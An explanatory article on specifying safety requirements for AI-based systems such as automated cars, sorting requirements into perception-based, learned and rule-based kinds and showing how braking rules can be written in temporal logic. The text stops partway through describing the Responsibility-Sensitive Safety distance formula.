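# Specifying safety-relevant AI systems with perception-based, learned and rule-based requirements

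## What a requirement is, and why learned components are hard to specify

Requirements engineering is the branch of systems and software engineering that deals with what a system must achieve. Engineers find out what people need from the system, write it down, and check that the written version is right. The written requirements are important for a safety-relevant system, one whose failure can injure or kill someone, because anyone who claims that the system is safe enough must be able to point to a statement of what "safe" means for it.

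The discipline developed around software that people program line by line. Cars and medical devices now also contain components that engineers train on data. Martínez-Fernández, Bogner and colleagues (2021) write in *Software Engineering for AI-Based Systems* that the behaviour of such systems comes from training data rather than program code. This change upsets the way requirements work for conventional software.

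### Requirements, domain assumptions and specifications

The software researchers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson worked out much of the vocabulary for requirements in the 1990s. They treated a requirement as a statement about the world, not about the computer. Zave later described the environment as "the only thing" that matters for requirements.

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, explains this with a lift. The customer wants the lift to come to the floor where somebody pressed the button. The control computer cannot move the car directly. It can only switch a motor on and off, set its direction and read sensors in the shaft. A few facts about lifts connect those actions with the customer's wish: the car can only move vertically, a sensor at each floor is on while the car is close to it, and a rising car travels another 8 inches after the motor stops. An engineer who knows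 these facts can work out when the computer must switch off the motor.

The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a glossary for students drawn from Zave and Jackson's work, gives each kind of statement a name. The requirement (R) is a condition that the customer wants to hold in the world. A domain assumption (D) is something that engineers take to be true of the world, with or without the machine. The specification (S) is what the machine must do, in terms that a programmer can implement directly. One relation ties them together:

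D, S ⊨ R

The formula means that if the domain assumptions (D) are true and the machine meets its specification (S), the requirement (R) must hold. Jackson used slightly different symbols and strictly required that R follow from D and S with no further knowledge of the environment. Programmers can then work from S alone, without knowing anything about lift shafts.

The relation also separates verification from validation, which people often confuse. Verification is checking that the system meets its written specification, S. Validation, which a verified system can still fail, is checking that the specification and the system serve the real need, including whether D is true and whether R is what people wanted.

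In *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde describes an automatic handbrake whose software releases the brake when a signal reports rising engine speed. The designer has assumed that engine speed rises only when the driver presses the accelerator, and that the driver presses it only to start moving. But switching on the air conditioning also raises engine speed, so the handbrake could release when the driver does not intend to move, even though the software meets its specification. Van Lamsweerde suggests that a serious incident during an Airbus A320 landing in Warsaw may have had a similar cause. The braking logic relied on the assumption that the wheels turn whenever the aircraft is moving along the runway, which is false when a plane slides on a film of water.

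### A car at a pedestrian crossing

One example of a safety requirement is that a car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 50 km/h must stop before the crossing whenever a pedestrian is on it or about to step onto it. All figures for this car are illustrative. The unit for counting failures is the encounter, which is one complete approach to an occupied crossing.

The system has three components. A camera model receives images and outputs a box around each pedestrian, with a confidence score. A predictor receives the pedestrians' recent positions and outputs where each of them will probably be over the next few seconds, and therefore whether anyone is about to step out. A braking controller, written as ordinary code, uses both outputs to decide when to brake. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, by Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, starts from the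 same hazard, a self-driving car that fails to stop for a pedestrian at a crossing.

Suppose the specification for the three components together is that full braking begins within 0.5 seconds after a pedestrian who is on the crossing, or about to step onto it, comes into the camera's view. Suppose also, as domain assumptions, that full braking slows the car by 7 metres per second every second, and that anyone who will be on the crossing is in view and recognisably heading there while the car is still 25 metres away.

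At 50 km/h the car covers 13.9 metres per second. It travels 6.9 metres before the brakes act and another 13.8 metres while braking, 20.7 metres in all. That is less than 25 metres, so the requirement follows from the specification and the assumptions. On a wet road, full braking might slow the car by only 5 metres per second every second. The total would then be 26.2 metres and the car would end up on the crossing, so the requirement would fail even though every component met its specification.

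So far this is like the lift example, but with more at stake. The new difficulty is in the specification's phrase "a pedestrian coming into the camera's view".

### How a model is trained and tested

The camera's model is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. To train it, engineers start with a collection of street images in which people have drawn a box around every pedestrian. These boxes are the ground truth, the accepted correct answer against which engineers score the model's output. A training program feeds the model an image, measures how far the output is from the ground truth, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times over the whole collection. This method is called supervised learning, and Hsu describes it for automatic emergency braking for pedestrians in *Verification and Validation of Machine Learning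 Applications in Advanced Driving Assistance Systems*. The predictor can learn in the same way from recordings of people walking, using what each person did next as the ground truth.

Testing uses images excluded from training. A false negative is a pedestrian the model misses, and a false positive is a detection where there is no pedestrian. If the test images contain 1,000 pedestrians and the model finds 980, it has missed 20, a false negative rate of 2 percent (again an illustrative figure). Accepting detections with lower confidence scores reduces false negatives but increases false positives, such as lamp posts detected as pedestrians. At the crossing, a false negative can kill a person, while a false positive makes the car brake unnecessarily, which mainly endangers anyone driving close behind.

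This method has two limits. The people who label the ground truth sometimes overlook a half-hidden child, and a test score describes performance only on images like those in the test. A model with a 2 percent miss rate in daylight may have a very different rate at night, which a daylight test cannot reveal. Engineers therefore write down an operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work, such as places, weather, speeds and users. For the example car, it might be marked crossings in towns, by day or under street lighting, without dense fog, at speeds up to 50 km/h. In the relation, the operational design domain is an explicitly stated part of D.

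### Why a "shall" statement fails

Engineers traditionally write each requirement on a component as a sentence with "shall", and then devise a test for it. This works well for the braking controller. "The controller shall command full braking within 0.1 seconds of receiving the occupied-crossing signal" names an input that a tester can produce and an output that the tester can time. It works less well for the camera model. "The model shall detect every pedestrian in the image" refers to pedestrians, but the model receives only numbers, about 6.2 million of them for one colour image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels.

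In Jackson's account, a specification may refer only to things that the machine and the world share. The camera shares pixel values with the world, so somebody has to supply a statement that links pixel values to pedestrians. In the handbrake example, the equivalent statement was that the signal reads "up" exactly when engine speed rises. For the camera, it would have to be "the image has property P exactly when a pedestrian is there", and nobody can write out P. For example, "taller than it is wide" includes lamp posts and excludes a crouching child. Adding more rules fixes some cases and breaks others. If someone could write out P, a programmer could implement it and there would be no reason to train a model.

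The word "pedestrian" is imprecise even before we consider pixels. Jackson advises engineers to build their descriptions only on terms whose instances people can recognise reliably, and he warns that everyday nouns often fail this test. His example is "flight", which may or may not include a cancelled flight. Similarly, it is unclear whether "pedestrian" includes a person pushing a bicycle, a person in a wheelchair, or a passenger with one foot out of a parked car. A committee can and should settle these cases by decree, but its ruling would be in words, and the camera model would still need P.

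A person can look at any single image and say whether it shows a pedestrian, which makes labelled test sets possible. According to *A Comprehensive Analysis of Methods to Write Requirements for Machine Learning Components* (2023), testable requirements are hard to write because the outcomes of machine learning are seldom known in advance. This common explanation needs some qualification, because the right outcome is known for an image that somebody has already labelled. But engineers lack a general statement that determines the right outcome for images the car has not yet encountered, and those are the ones that matter for safety.

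### How the argument developed

The problem predates the current wave of machine learning. In 2012, Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues at TÜV SÜD and Bosch examined the functional safety standard for road vehicles, then only months old, in *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems*. They compared two generations of driver aids. Anti-lock brakes and stability control rest on physical models of the car that are complete enough for engineers to derive a full specification. A system that reacts to traffic has to interpret what other road users are doing and predict what they will do next. Its models rest on assumptions that will sometimes be false, but the system could not act in time without them. Spanfelner and colleagues considered this weakness fundamental and did not think better sensors or computers would remove it.

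One of their cases is an airbag that had come before a court. The designers had represented "accident" as acceleration beyond a certain threshold. Every accident produces such acceleration, but so can other events, and the airbag's electronics cannot distinguish them from accidents. Spanfelner and colleagues also note that verification is possible only for inputs where the description of the system defines an output, which applies directly to trained models.

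Even so, the airbag's designers had completely specified what it should do at every level of acceleration. Their mistake was in D, in what they took acceleration to mean. With a trained camera model, S itself is incomplete. Salay and colleagues (2017) made this argument about machine learning in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*. The standard assumes that engineers fully specify each component and then verify every refinement against that specification, and Salay and colleagues asked what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be. They cited evidence that rules can only partly capture such categories, and that people also need examples.

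They proposed keeping whatever rules are available as a partial specification, which states some, but not necessarily all, of the properties a correct output must have. For example, if no pedestrian is more than 9 feet tall, a simple check can reject any detected "pedestrian" who is. They also wanted requirements on the training data, and suggested running several recognisers built on different models and data, so that disagreement between them would signal a possible failure. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), Rick Salay and Krzysztof Czarnecki then went through the software part of the standard requirement by requirement, adapting it to supervised learning. They later wrote a separate paper on partial specifications.

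Rules like the height rule remove false positives but not false negatives, because they only check objects the model has detected. For the car at the crossing, false negatives are the deadlier error, and adding more rules of the same type ("stands on a surface", "moves slower than a car") does not prevent them.

To address this gap, Rahimi, Guo and colleagues (2019) proposed in a position paper, *Toward requirements specification for machine-learned components*, to extract a "universally accepted benchmark" for a concept such as "pedestrian" and compare the training images and the finished model against it. If the benchmark included wheelchair users and the training images showed none, for example, engineers would know what to add. Barzamini, Rahimi and colleagues (2022) tested this idea by automatically gathering existing semantic knowledge about pedestrians and extending leading pedestrian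 datasets to match. They report that the result met accuracy requirements better than brute-force training did. This proof of concept, as they call it, is encouraging for datasets, but a list of the kinds of pedestrian that matter still falls short of defining a pedestrian. Chechik (2019), one of Rahimi's co-authors, said in a talk, *Uncertain Requirements, Assurance and Machine Learning*, that learning is attractive for concepts that people cannot specify, but that assuring the safety of the result is then very challenging.

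How widely do researchers share this view? Umm-e-Habiba, Haug and colleagues (2024), in *How Mature is Requirements Engineering for AI-based Systems?*, mapped the literature up to July 2023. They started from 1,790 search results and ended with 126 papers, from which they drew 27 types of challenge in nine categories. Requirements specification had five types, more than any other category:

- requirements that are hard to state concretely, with the pedestrian detector among the examples
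- incomplete or incorrect knowledge
- functionality that emerges late and that nobody can specify in advance
- new kinds of quality requirement, such as explainability
- a lack of suitable guidelines for documenting AI

Umm-e-Habiba and colleagues conclude that specification is among the most prevalent challenges, but their count covers only the distinct kinds of difficulty they sorted under that heading. It doesn't measure how often engineers run into those difficulties or how much harm they do. It may be more informative that, of the 77 papers in the study that discuss specification, 30 introduce a new way of doing it and only three use an established one. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) had reached a similar result by comparing machine-learning models with a conventional standard for software quality. It found that missing requirements specifications and weak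 robustness did the most damage to the standard's quality model.

The newest work keeps Zave and Jackson's relation but drops the aim of filling it in completely beforehand. *From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) tested a learned pedestrian detector with a conventionally programmed braking controller in a driving simulator, varying the weather and the pedestrian's size, clothing and direction of crossing. The car failed to brake properly in some scenarios with children, who look small to the camera, some with pedestrians crossing from left to right, and some with bad weather. Each failure occurred in a situation that D seems to allow but in which S does not deliver R. Engineers can then change the system, state the requirement more precisely, or redraw the operational design domain.

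Bennaceur and colleagues do not claim to find every failure, since the search covers only the kinds of scenario that somebody thought to describe. They reasonably treat a failure in extreme fog as a sign that the domain was too loosely defined. The third remedy, excluding fog from the domain, restores the relation on paper, but it helps on the road only if something stops the car from driving itself into fog.

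## How to sort requirements into the three categories

A requirement that the car must not drive itself in dense fog combines two requirements. The car has to recognise the fog, which it will sometimes fail to do, and it has to slow down whenever it recognises fog, which ordinary code can do every time. Testers need real or simulated fog to check the first, but only an artificial signal to check the second. If the two are written as one, people can mistake evidence that the car meets the second for evidence that it meets both.

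Requirements can be sorted by their standard of correctness, which is whatever would determine whether the system got it right. This is more useful than requirements engineers' existing division into functional requirements, which state what a system does, and non-functional requirements, which state how well it does it (for example, how fast or how securely). Umm-e-Habiba and colleagues list this existing division among the things that AI-based systems make difficult. For example, a limit on a pedestrian detector's miss rate looks non-functional, but detecting pedestrians is not a meaningful function if the detector is allowed to miss any number of them.

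### Where the standard of correctness comes from

A perception-based requirement states what the system must recognise, under which conditions and how reliably. Whether the system is correct depends on the state of the world, such as whether somebody was on the crossing. *The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety cases for the perception components of automated vehicles, defines a perception task as a function T: X → Y. For the camera, X is the set of possible images, Y is the set of possible collections of bounding boxes, and T gives the true boxes for each image. Engineers build a component, C: X → Y, to approximate T, and different detectors can approximate the same T with different accuracy. The requirement limits how often, and how badly, C may depart from T.

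For safety, the state of the world is a better standard for a detector than human sight. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) states the human standard in its title, and Berry, in *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence*, a talk that uses stop-sign recognition as its example, argues that an AI for such tasks must mimic human beings. By that standard, a detector makes no error when it misses a child whom no human driver could have seen, even though the child is there. Engineers who don't expect the camera to see through a parked van can write that into the conditions, where somebody can check how often parked vans hide children.

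A rule-based requirement is an explicit condition that must hold every time it applies. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) contrasts such pass-or-fail statements, which are typical of formal verification, with the cost and reward functions of machine learning, which grade results as better or worse.

A learned requirement describes behaviour that engineers can specify only through examples, outcomes or judgements, so the system must learn it from data. "Give way considerately" is a learned requirement because no measurement at the crossing would show whether the car was considerate. Engineers can only collect examples of driving that people approve of, or ask people to judge what the car did.

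The name "learned" can be confusing because engineers also train almost every camera model. The difference is that they can say in advance what the right answer is for a camera model, namely a box around each person who is there, but cannot do so for a learned requirement.

A practical test is to ask whether a label could be wrong. If a labeller overlooks a child at a crossing, a witness could prove the label wrong. But if three raters call a manoeuvre considerate and two do not, no further evidence can settle the disagreement, so the engineers have to decide whose judgement to use.

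This difference helps with a disagreement about whether training data can serve as requirements. According to *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (2022), engineers could treat the data in supervised learning as detailed requirements. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) calls training data an implicit specification of what a perception component should detect, though an imprecise one that engineers must check for correctness and completeness. Salay and Czarnecki reject the idea in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*. They argue that a specification covers a potentially infinite set of cases, while a training set is always incomplete and may not be representative.

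For perception-based requirements, Salay and Czarnecki seem clearly right. The world is the standard, and the data are a sample of it that sometimes contains mistakes. For learned requirements, the other view is more plausible, because the examples may be the best statement of the requirement that anyone has. The examples are still incomplete, so whoever writes the requirement also has to specify who will judge the cases they leave out.

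### Why components are the wrong thing to sort

Sorting the components instead of the requirements would be simpler, but it fails in general. It fits the example car fairly well, where the camera model would be perception-based, the predictor learned and the braking controller rule-based. *2.3 Implementing requirements using machine learning (ML)*, part of the University of York's guidance on assuring autonomous systems, divides such a system into sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. It notes that machine learning can implement any of the four, although in practice it is mostly used for understanding and deciding.

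If the manufacturer replaced the hand-written braking controller with a trained one, the requirement to command full braking within 0.1 seconds of the occupied-crossing signal would still be rule-based, because its condition would be just as exact. The only change would be how the manufacturer shows that the controller meets the requirement.

A single component can also have requirements of different kinds. The camera model must report the pedestrians who are there (perception-based), and every box it outputs must lie within the image (rule-based). An engineer who classifies the whole model as perception-based may forget that the second requirement allows no exceptions.

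Sorting by the type of learning has a similar weakness. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) considers requirements separately for supervised learning, unsupervised learning (finding patterns in unlabelled data) and reinforcement learning (learning from rewards and penalties). This is useful for choosing performance measures, but one system can use more than one type of learning. According to the same document, YOLO, a widely used object detector, finds typical box shapes by unsupervised clustering and classifies objects by supervised learning. The requirement to detect a pedestrian at a crossing is the same whichever method its developers used.

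### Three questions in order

To sort a requirement, an engineer can ask three questions and stop at the first "yes":

1. Can we state the condition exactly, with all its exceptions, in quantities that the machine can read, and must it hold every time? If so, the requirement is rule-based.
2. If not, is there a fact, at the moment when the system has to answer, that an observer on the spot could check? If so, it is perception-based.
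3. If neither, which examples, outcomes or judgements define success? The requirement is learned, and the answer to this question belongs in its text.

Each qualification in the first question excludes requirements that only look like rules. "Stop whenever a pedestrian is on the crossing" sounds exact, but the machine cannot directly measure whether a pedestrian is there. Checkmate is an exact goal for a chess program, but nobody can require the program to achieve it in every game, so it serves as an outcome for judging learned play.

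Exceptions make requirements harder to sort. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) describes a drone that is about to crash and may have to break the rule against leaving its permitted area to avoid coming down among people. If engineers can list such exceptions exactly, they can write them into the condition and the requirement stays rule-based. If the exception is "unless a sensible pilot would do otherwise", the requirement goes on to the third question, at least for those cases.

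The order of the questions matters because an observer could also check many exact conditions, just as a roadside camera can check a car's speed. Someone who asked the second question first would call the speed limit perception-based and might accept an occasional violation, even though ordinary code can enforce the limit on measured speed every time.

A missing specification also rules out many established ways of checking software. ISO 26262 lists 83 software methods. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* calculates how many of the verification and testing methods remain usable, giving more weight to those the standard recommends more strongly. Without a specification, about half of each kind become unusable, even when people can understand how the software works. If there is a specification but nobody can interpret the software, as with most neural networks, about three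 quarters of the verification methods become unusable but 97 percent of the testing methods remain. An exact requirement is therefore worth having even for a trained model.

However, an exact rule can miss part of what a learned requirement covers. An engineer could replace "brake without alarming the passengers" with "brake at no more than 3 m/s² unless a collision is near". That limit is testable and probably useful, but a car could obey it and still lurch unpleasantly between braking and coasting. The engineer should add the limit as an extra rule, keep the learned requirement, and still have passengers rate the ride.

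The table applies the questions to ten requirements for the example car. All figures are illustrative.

| Requirement | What settles whether the car met it | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Command full braking within 0.1 seconds of the occupied-crossing signal | Two times in the car's log | Rule-based |
| Keep the measured speed at or below 50 km/h | The speed reading | Rule-based |
| Start braking if no camera image arrives for 0.2 seconds | The arrival times of the images | Rule-based |
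| Report anyone on the crossing by the time the car is 25 metres away, within a stated miss rate | Whether somebody was there | Perception-based |
| Place each reported pedestrian within 0.5 metres of the true position | A measurement at the crossing | Perception-based |
| Report a wet road surface | The state of the road | Perception-based |
| Forecast whether a person at the kerb will step out within 2 seconds | What people did next in recorded encounters | Learned |
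| Brake without alarming the passengers | Passengers' ratings | Learned |
| Always yield to a pedestrian who intends to cross | Different things for different parts | Mixed |
| Do not drive in dense fog | Different things for different parts | Mixed |

The forecast is the least certain of these placements. It seems safer to treat it as learned than as perception-based, with recorded outcomes as its standard. Anyone can see two seconds later whether the person stepped out, but the car has to make the forecast before then, and its driving affects the outcome. A pedestrian may step out if the car slows down and wait if it keeps going. A recorded outcome therefore shows what happened after one particular approach and is weaker evidence of what would have happened after another. For that reason, it also seems safer to state how the car was driving in the recordings.

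### Splitting a mixed requirement

"Always yield to a pedestrian who intends to cross" fails the first question because no instrument reads intentions. It does poorly on the second as well, since an observer can see a person standing at the kerb but not what that person means to do. Yet "always" asks for a guarantee. The sentence contains three requirements:

- The camera model shall report every person within 3 metres of the crossing, within a stated miss rate (perception-based).
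- The predictor shall estimate the probability that each reported person intends to cross, judged against what people did in recorded encounters and, where somebody hesitated or turned back, against the verdicts of a named panel (learned).
- Whenever that estimate is above 0.2 and the car can still stop before the crossing, the controller shall command braking (rule-based).

"Always" now applies only to the last requirement. The car could always obey that rule and still hit someone if the camera model missed the person or the predictor put the probability at 0.1. The split shows which component's errors cause this danger, though it cannot remove it. It also makes explicit the choice of 0.2 as the threshold, which the original sentence left out. A lower threshold would protect more pedestrians but also make the car stop for more people who are only waiting for a bus.

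The fog requirement needs only two parts once somebody has defined "dense". Suppose dense fog means visibility below 100 metres. First, the car must report the visibility to within a stated error, and an observer with a visibility meter could check the report. Second, whenever the reported visibility is below 100 metres, the controller must begin to slow the car and ask the driver to take over.

Manufacturers struggle with the first of these parts. Practitioners interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023) said their challenges included detecting the operational design domain and when the car has left it. An engineer who wrote "do not drive in dense fog" as a plain rule would leave the problem of detecting fog out of the specification.

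A real list of requirements shows that splitting also matters outside cars. The University of York's *2.2.1.2 Defining understanding requirements* describes ACTIONS, a project that uses a trained model on board a small satellite to detect active fires. The team did not use the three categories, but most of its system requirements are easy to place. The service must identify 95 percent of the visible fires that the satellite's instrument records in its area, and must locate each within 200 metres. Both requirements are perception-based. The service must also inform the emergency services within three hours of the fire starting. This requirement is harder to place because it sets a fixed time limit, but the satellite cannot measure when a fire starts. Meeting the deadline also depends on having several satellites in orbit, so the team kept the requirement at system level instead of assigning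 it to the model.

For the trained model, the team counted a fire as real only if it met a published threshold for labelling fires in satellite images. A farmer standing beside a smaller or cooler fire would still call it real. So even a perception-based requirement needs an explicit standard for what counts as fact, and here the team chose one that its labelled images could support.

### Failure and evidence in each category

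An engineer who knows the category of a requirement also knows roughly what would count against it and what sort of evidence to collect.

| Category | What counts as a failure | Suitable evidence | What that evidence cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception-based | Errors, under the stated conditions, above the permitted rate or size | Tests on labelled samples from the operational design domain | Performance in conditions missing from the sample, or whether the system will see the next pedestrian |
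| Learned | Behaviour that the named judges reject, or outcomes below the agreed standard | Fresh examples, trials in varied scenarios, ratings | Whether the judges and examples represent what safety needs, or how the system behaves far from the examples |
| Rule-based | Any single violation | Proof, analysis of the code, tests at the limits of the condition | Whether the signals in the rule match the world, or whether the rule is the right one |

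The first definition of failure is the most uncomfortable because a detector can miss a pedestrian, and a person can die, while the perception-based requirement remains satisfied as long as the miss rate is within its limit. Meeting the requirement does not make the death acceptable, and engineers should still investigate it. Checking the miss rate requires statistical testing over a large number of encounters, because a single miss cannot refute a claim about a rate and a hundred consecutive detections are too few to establish a very low one.

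The last column of the table shows the weakness for rules, which is that a mathematical proof can cover every possible value of the occupied-crossing signal without showing whether the signal is on when somebody is crossing. The most impressive evidence in the table therefore covers the part of the system that was easiest to specify.

### Where the three categories come from

No published paper or standard appears to set out these exact three categories. They combine three older distinctions. The first is between rules and examples, which Salay and Czarnecki apply to machine learning. The second, from *The missing link*, is between a perception task and the component that implements it. The third is between pass-or-fail and graded objectives.

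The closest precedent is a framework by Fisher and colleagues, which sorts an autonomous system's decisions into three layers. The reactions layer handles low-level control, as an autopilot does. The rules layer follows explicit rules, such as the rules of the air. The principles layer handles unusual situations that no rule covers, where a human pilot would rely on airmanship. They also discuss certifying the system layer by layer, reasoning that different kinds of decision need different kinds of evidence.

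Their rules layer corresponds closely to rule-based requirements, but the other two categories match less well. Recognition has no separate layer, although the example car is most likely to fail there. Their principles are explicit priorities that a program can reason with, such as preferring damage to property over injury to people, whereas a learned requirement is for cases where nobody has managed to write such priorities down.

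Nobody appears to have tested whether the three-way division is useful. A simple first test would be to have two groups of engineers sort the same list of requirements separately and compare results. If they often disagreed about cases like the forecast, the questions would need rewriting. Showing that sorting leads to safer systems would be much harder, because it would require comparing whole projects. Practitioners interviewed by Habibullah and colleagues reported trouble with breaking requirements down and putting numbers on quality. Their difficulties suggest a need for some such scheme, but aren't evidence that this one meets it.

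### Other ways of dividing requirements

Some existing classifications serve other purposes, and engineers can use them alongside the three categories. The University of York's classification divides a system by function into sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. Under its *2.2.1 Defining requirements for SUDA elements*, engineers work out what each element must achieve for the whole system to be safe, given assumptions such as whether it must work at night or in heavy rain. A team can use this to assign responsibilities, but not to determine what type of evidence a requirement needs, because "command full braking within 0.1 seconds" and "brake without alarming the passengers" both belong to deciding. It makes sense to allocate requirements to functions first and then sort them into the three categories within each function.

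Goal models, diagrams in which engineers break a broad goal into smaller ones until each has an owner, also allocate responsibility. Bennaceur and colleagues break the goal of a safe pedestrian crossing into detecting the crossing, which they assign to the perception component, and braking for it, which they assign to the braking component. The model also records an assumption that the crossing is visible. Both smaller goals begin with "Always", though a trained detector will achieve the first only at some rate, while code can guarantee the second. Marking each goal with its category would show this difference. The model does separate out "soft" goals, such as smooth braking, which the system should pursue as far as it can. Emergency braking may conflict with smooth braking, and most people would want it to take priority.

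Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist known for his work on verification, has proposed two distinctions that challenge the scheme more directly. *A Reference Architecture for Autonomous Networks* (Sifakis, Li and colleagues, 2025) separates technical systems, whose inputs and outputs have an exact mathematical relation, from non-technical ones, whose inputs or outputs need interpretation. Image analysis and ChatGPT are non-technical in this sense, and the paper concludes that nobody can objectively validate that such systems are correct.

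The first of the three sorting questions makes almost the same distinction, but the conclusion seems too strong for the camera model. Although interpreting an image takes judgement, whether a person stood on the crossing does not depend on anyone's interpretation once a ruling has settled the doubtful cases, so recognition should have a separate category from considerate driving.

The other distinction, between behavioural and cognitive properties, is harder to fit into the three categories. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) defines behavioural properties as concerning what an agent does, and cognitive ones as depending on how it uses its knowledge to reach decisions. Sifakis objects that researchers assess cognitive properties by looking only at behaviour. In his terms, all three categories are behavioural. "Understand why pedestrians have priority" would become a learned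 requirement with a set of judged examples, and he would say that this leaves out the understanding. The car's behaviour is what matters to the person on the crossing, but a car that stops for the wrong reasons may well fail in a situation that no example covered. His objection therefore weakens any argument that success on the examples will carry over to new situations.

Sifakis also distinguishes invariant goals, which an agent must respect continuously, from transient goals, which it completes and sets aside. A car that never moves satisfies every invariant goal about pedestrians. Engineers would not learn from the three sorting questions that a list of requirements permits this, so they have to check separately that the list also requires some progress.

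The most recent alternative rates whole systems. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes how one group from a 2024 workshop rated case studies from 0 to 5 on ten criteria, including risk, the complexity of perception, regulation and how quickly a human would have to take over. The group also rated how much each system needed properties such as safety, security and fairness. The ratings form a shape on a radar plot, and the group suggests choosing verification techniques whose own plots have a similar shape. Someone would first have to draw the plots for the techniques, and the group calls its ratings subjective. Some criteria also barely distinguished the systems, since every case study scored 4 or 5 for risk and 2 or 3 for change.

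Such a rating could help a team decide early where to spend its effort. But it gives the whole car one profile, even when some of its requirements need proof and others need passengers' opinions. Farrell and colleagues come close to that problem when they discuss how hard it is to define what a learning system should do. Their two examples are "avoid collisions with pedestrians" and "be polite and let people pass when culturally appropriate". The same car may have to do both, and an observer can check the first without knowing the local culture.

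## Writing and checking rules that must always hold

Engineers do better to write the braking rule before specifying what the car must recognise, even though the car has to see a pedestrian before it can brake for one. The rule "Brake for a pedestrian in the path" refers to a pedestrian and a path, and it also needs a distance to specify when the car should brake. The car must recognise all of these, and an exact version of the rule shows how early and how precisely it must do so.

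### Turning a sentence into a formula

The English sentence doesn't state how hard the car should brake, how soon, or for how long. Writing the rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time, makes these gaps visible. Signal temporal logic is a version for continuously changing quantities such as speed. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of driving rules and simulated traffic, uses two operators from this logic. G ("globally") means that a condition holds throughout an interval, and F ("eventually") means that it holds at least once during it.

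For the example car at 50 km/h, a first attempt could be:

G ((p ∧ d ≤ 19) → F≤0.5 b)

- p is true whenever the camera model reports a pedestrian in the car's path.
- d is the distance in metres from the front of the car to the crossing.
- b is true whenever the brakes are fully on.
- ∧ means "and", and → means "if the left side is true, the right side must be true too".
- F≤0.5 means "at some moment within the next 0.5 seconds".
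- G, with no time limit, means that all of this holds at every moment of the drive.

The formula looks right, but F asks for only one moment of full braking. A controller that tapped the brakes for an instant every half-second would satisfy it and still hit the pedestrian. This version closes the gap:

G ((p ∧ d ≤ 19) → F≤0.5 G≤2 (b ∨ v = 0))

Here v is the car's speed and ∨ means "or". Within half a second, the car must now start a period of at least 2 seconds in which it is always either braking fully or standing still. Stopping from 50 km/h takes 1.7 seconds with the brakes assumed below, so 2 seconds is enough. As a side effect, the car waits about 2 seconds after the pedestrian has left, which seems acceptable.

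Chang and colleagues include a similar rule among the 19 in their benchmark. The rule requires a car to slow down by at least a set amount if it is about to come too close to a pedestrian or cyclist and is approaching faster than a set speed. Someone has to choose four thresholds for this rule: how far ahead in time to look, the distance, the speed and the deceleration.

Engineers who prefer not to write formulas can use FRET, an open-source tool that NASA's Ames Research Center developed with other research teams. FRET translates requirements written in a restricted form of English into temporal logic. According to *Plenty to FRET About* (2026), the form has fields for scope, condition, component, probability, timing and response, plus the word "shall". The first attempt above would read roughly as "In automatic mode, when pedestrian_reported and distance <= 19, the controller shall within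 0.5 seconds satisfy full_braking." FRET also supports checking whether any system could meet all the requirements together. This check should find the conflict if another requirement limits braking to 3 m/s² without exception. Engineers have used FRET in aerospace, robotics and medical devices.

*Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) counts 160 combinations of scope, condition and timing in the original FRET and adds a probability field. A requirement to respond "with probability 0.98" isn't rule-based, because it permits failures, but exact wording is just as useful for it.

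### Where the 19 metres comes from

The threshold in the formula depends on two illustrative assumptions about the car. Full braking takes effect 0.5 seconds after the camera model reports the pedestrian, and the car then slows at 8 m/s², slightly more than the 7 m/s² in the earlier calculation.

At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, the car again travels 6.9 metres before the brakes act. The braking distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, 13.9² / (2 × 8) = 12.1 metres. The total is 19 metres, so the camera model must have recognised the pedestrian by the time the car is 19 metres away. If the model needs 0.3 seconds of images before it reports anyone, the car covers another 4.2 metres, and the pedestrian must be in view from at least 23.2 metres away.

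A fixed distance of 19 metres is right only at 50 km/h. A car that has already slowed to 20 km/h can stop in 4.7 metres, so making it brake fully at 19 metres would be odd. A better rule uses 0.5v + v²/16, with v in metres per second, which the controller can recalculate continuously.

The rule guarantees that the car will stop before the crossing only if the report of a pedestrian arrives in time. If a pedestrian steps out when the car is 15 metres away, the car can brake as the rule requires and still reach the crossing at about 29 km/h.

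### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The same reasoning can cover other traffic. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They doubted that test driving could ever show that a car's decisions were safe. They estimated that supporting a claim of one fatality per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and that any change to the planning software would mean driving them again. They wanted rules that engineers could check by proof.

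RSS formalises five pieces of common sense:

- Do not run into the car in front.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Treat right of way as something other drivers give, not something to take.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

For the first of these, the model calculates the smallest safe distance between a rear car and a front car travelling in the same direction:

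d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a_accel ρ² + (v_r + a_accel ρ)² / (2 a_brake) − v_f² / (2 a_front)

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. The speeds of the rear and front cars are v_r and v_f, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers during that time if it accelerates at a_accel, the maximum the model allows. The third term is its braking distance afterwards, braking at no less than a_brake. The last term is the distance the front car travels if it brakes at a_front, the hardest braking the model assumes.

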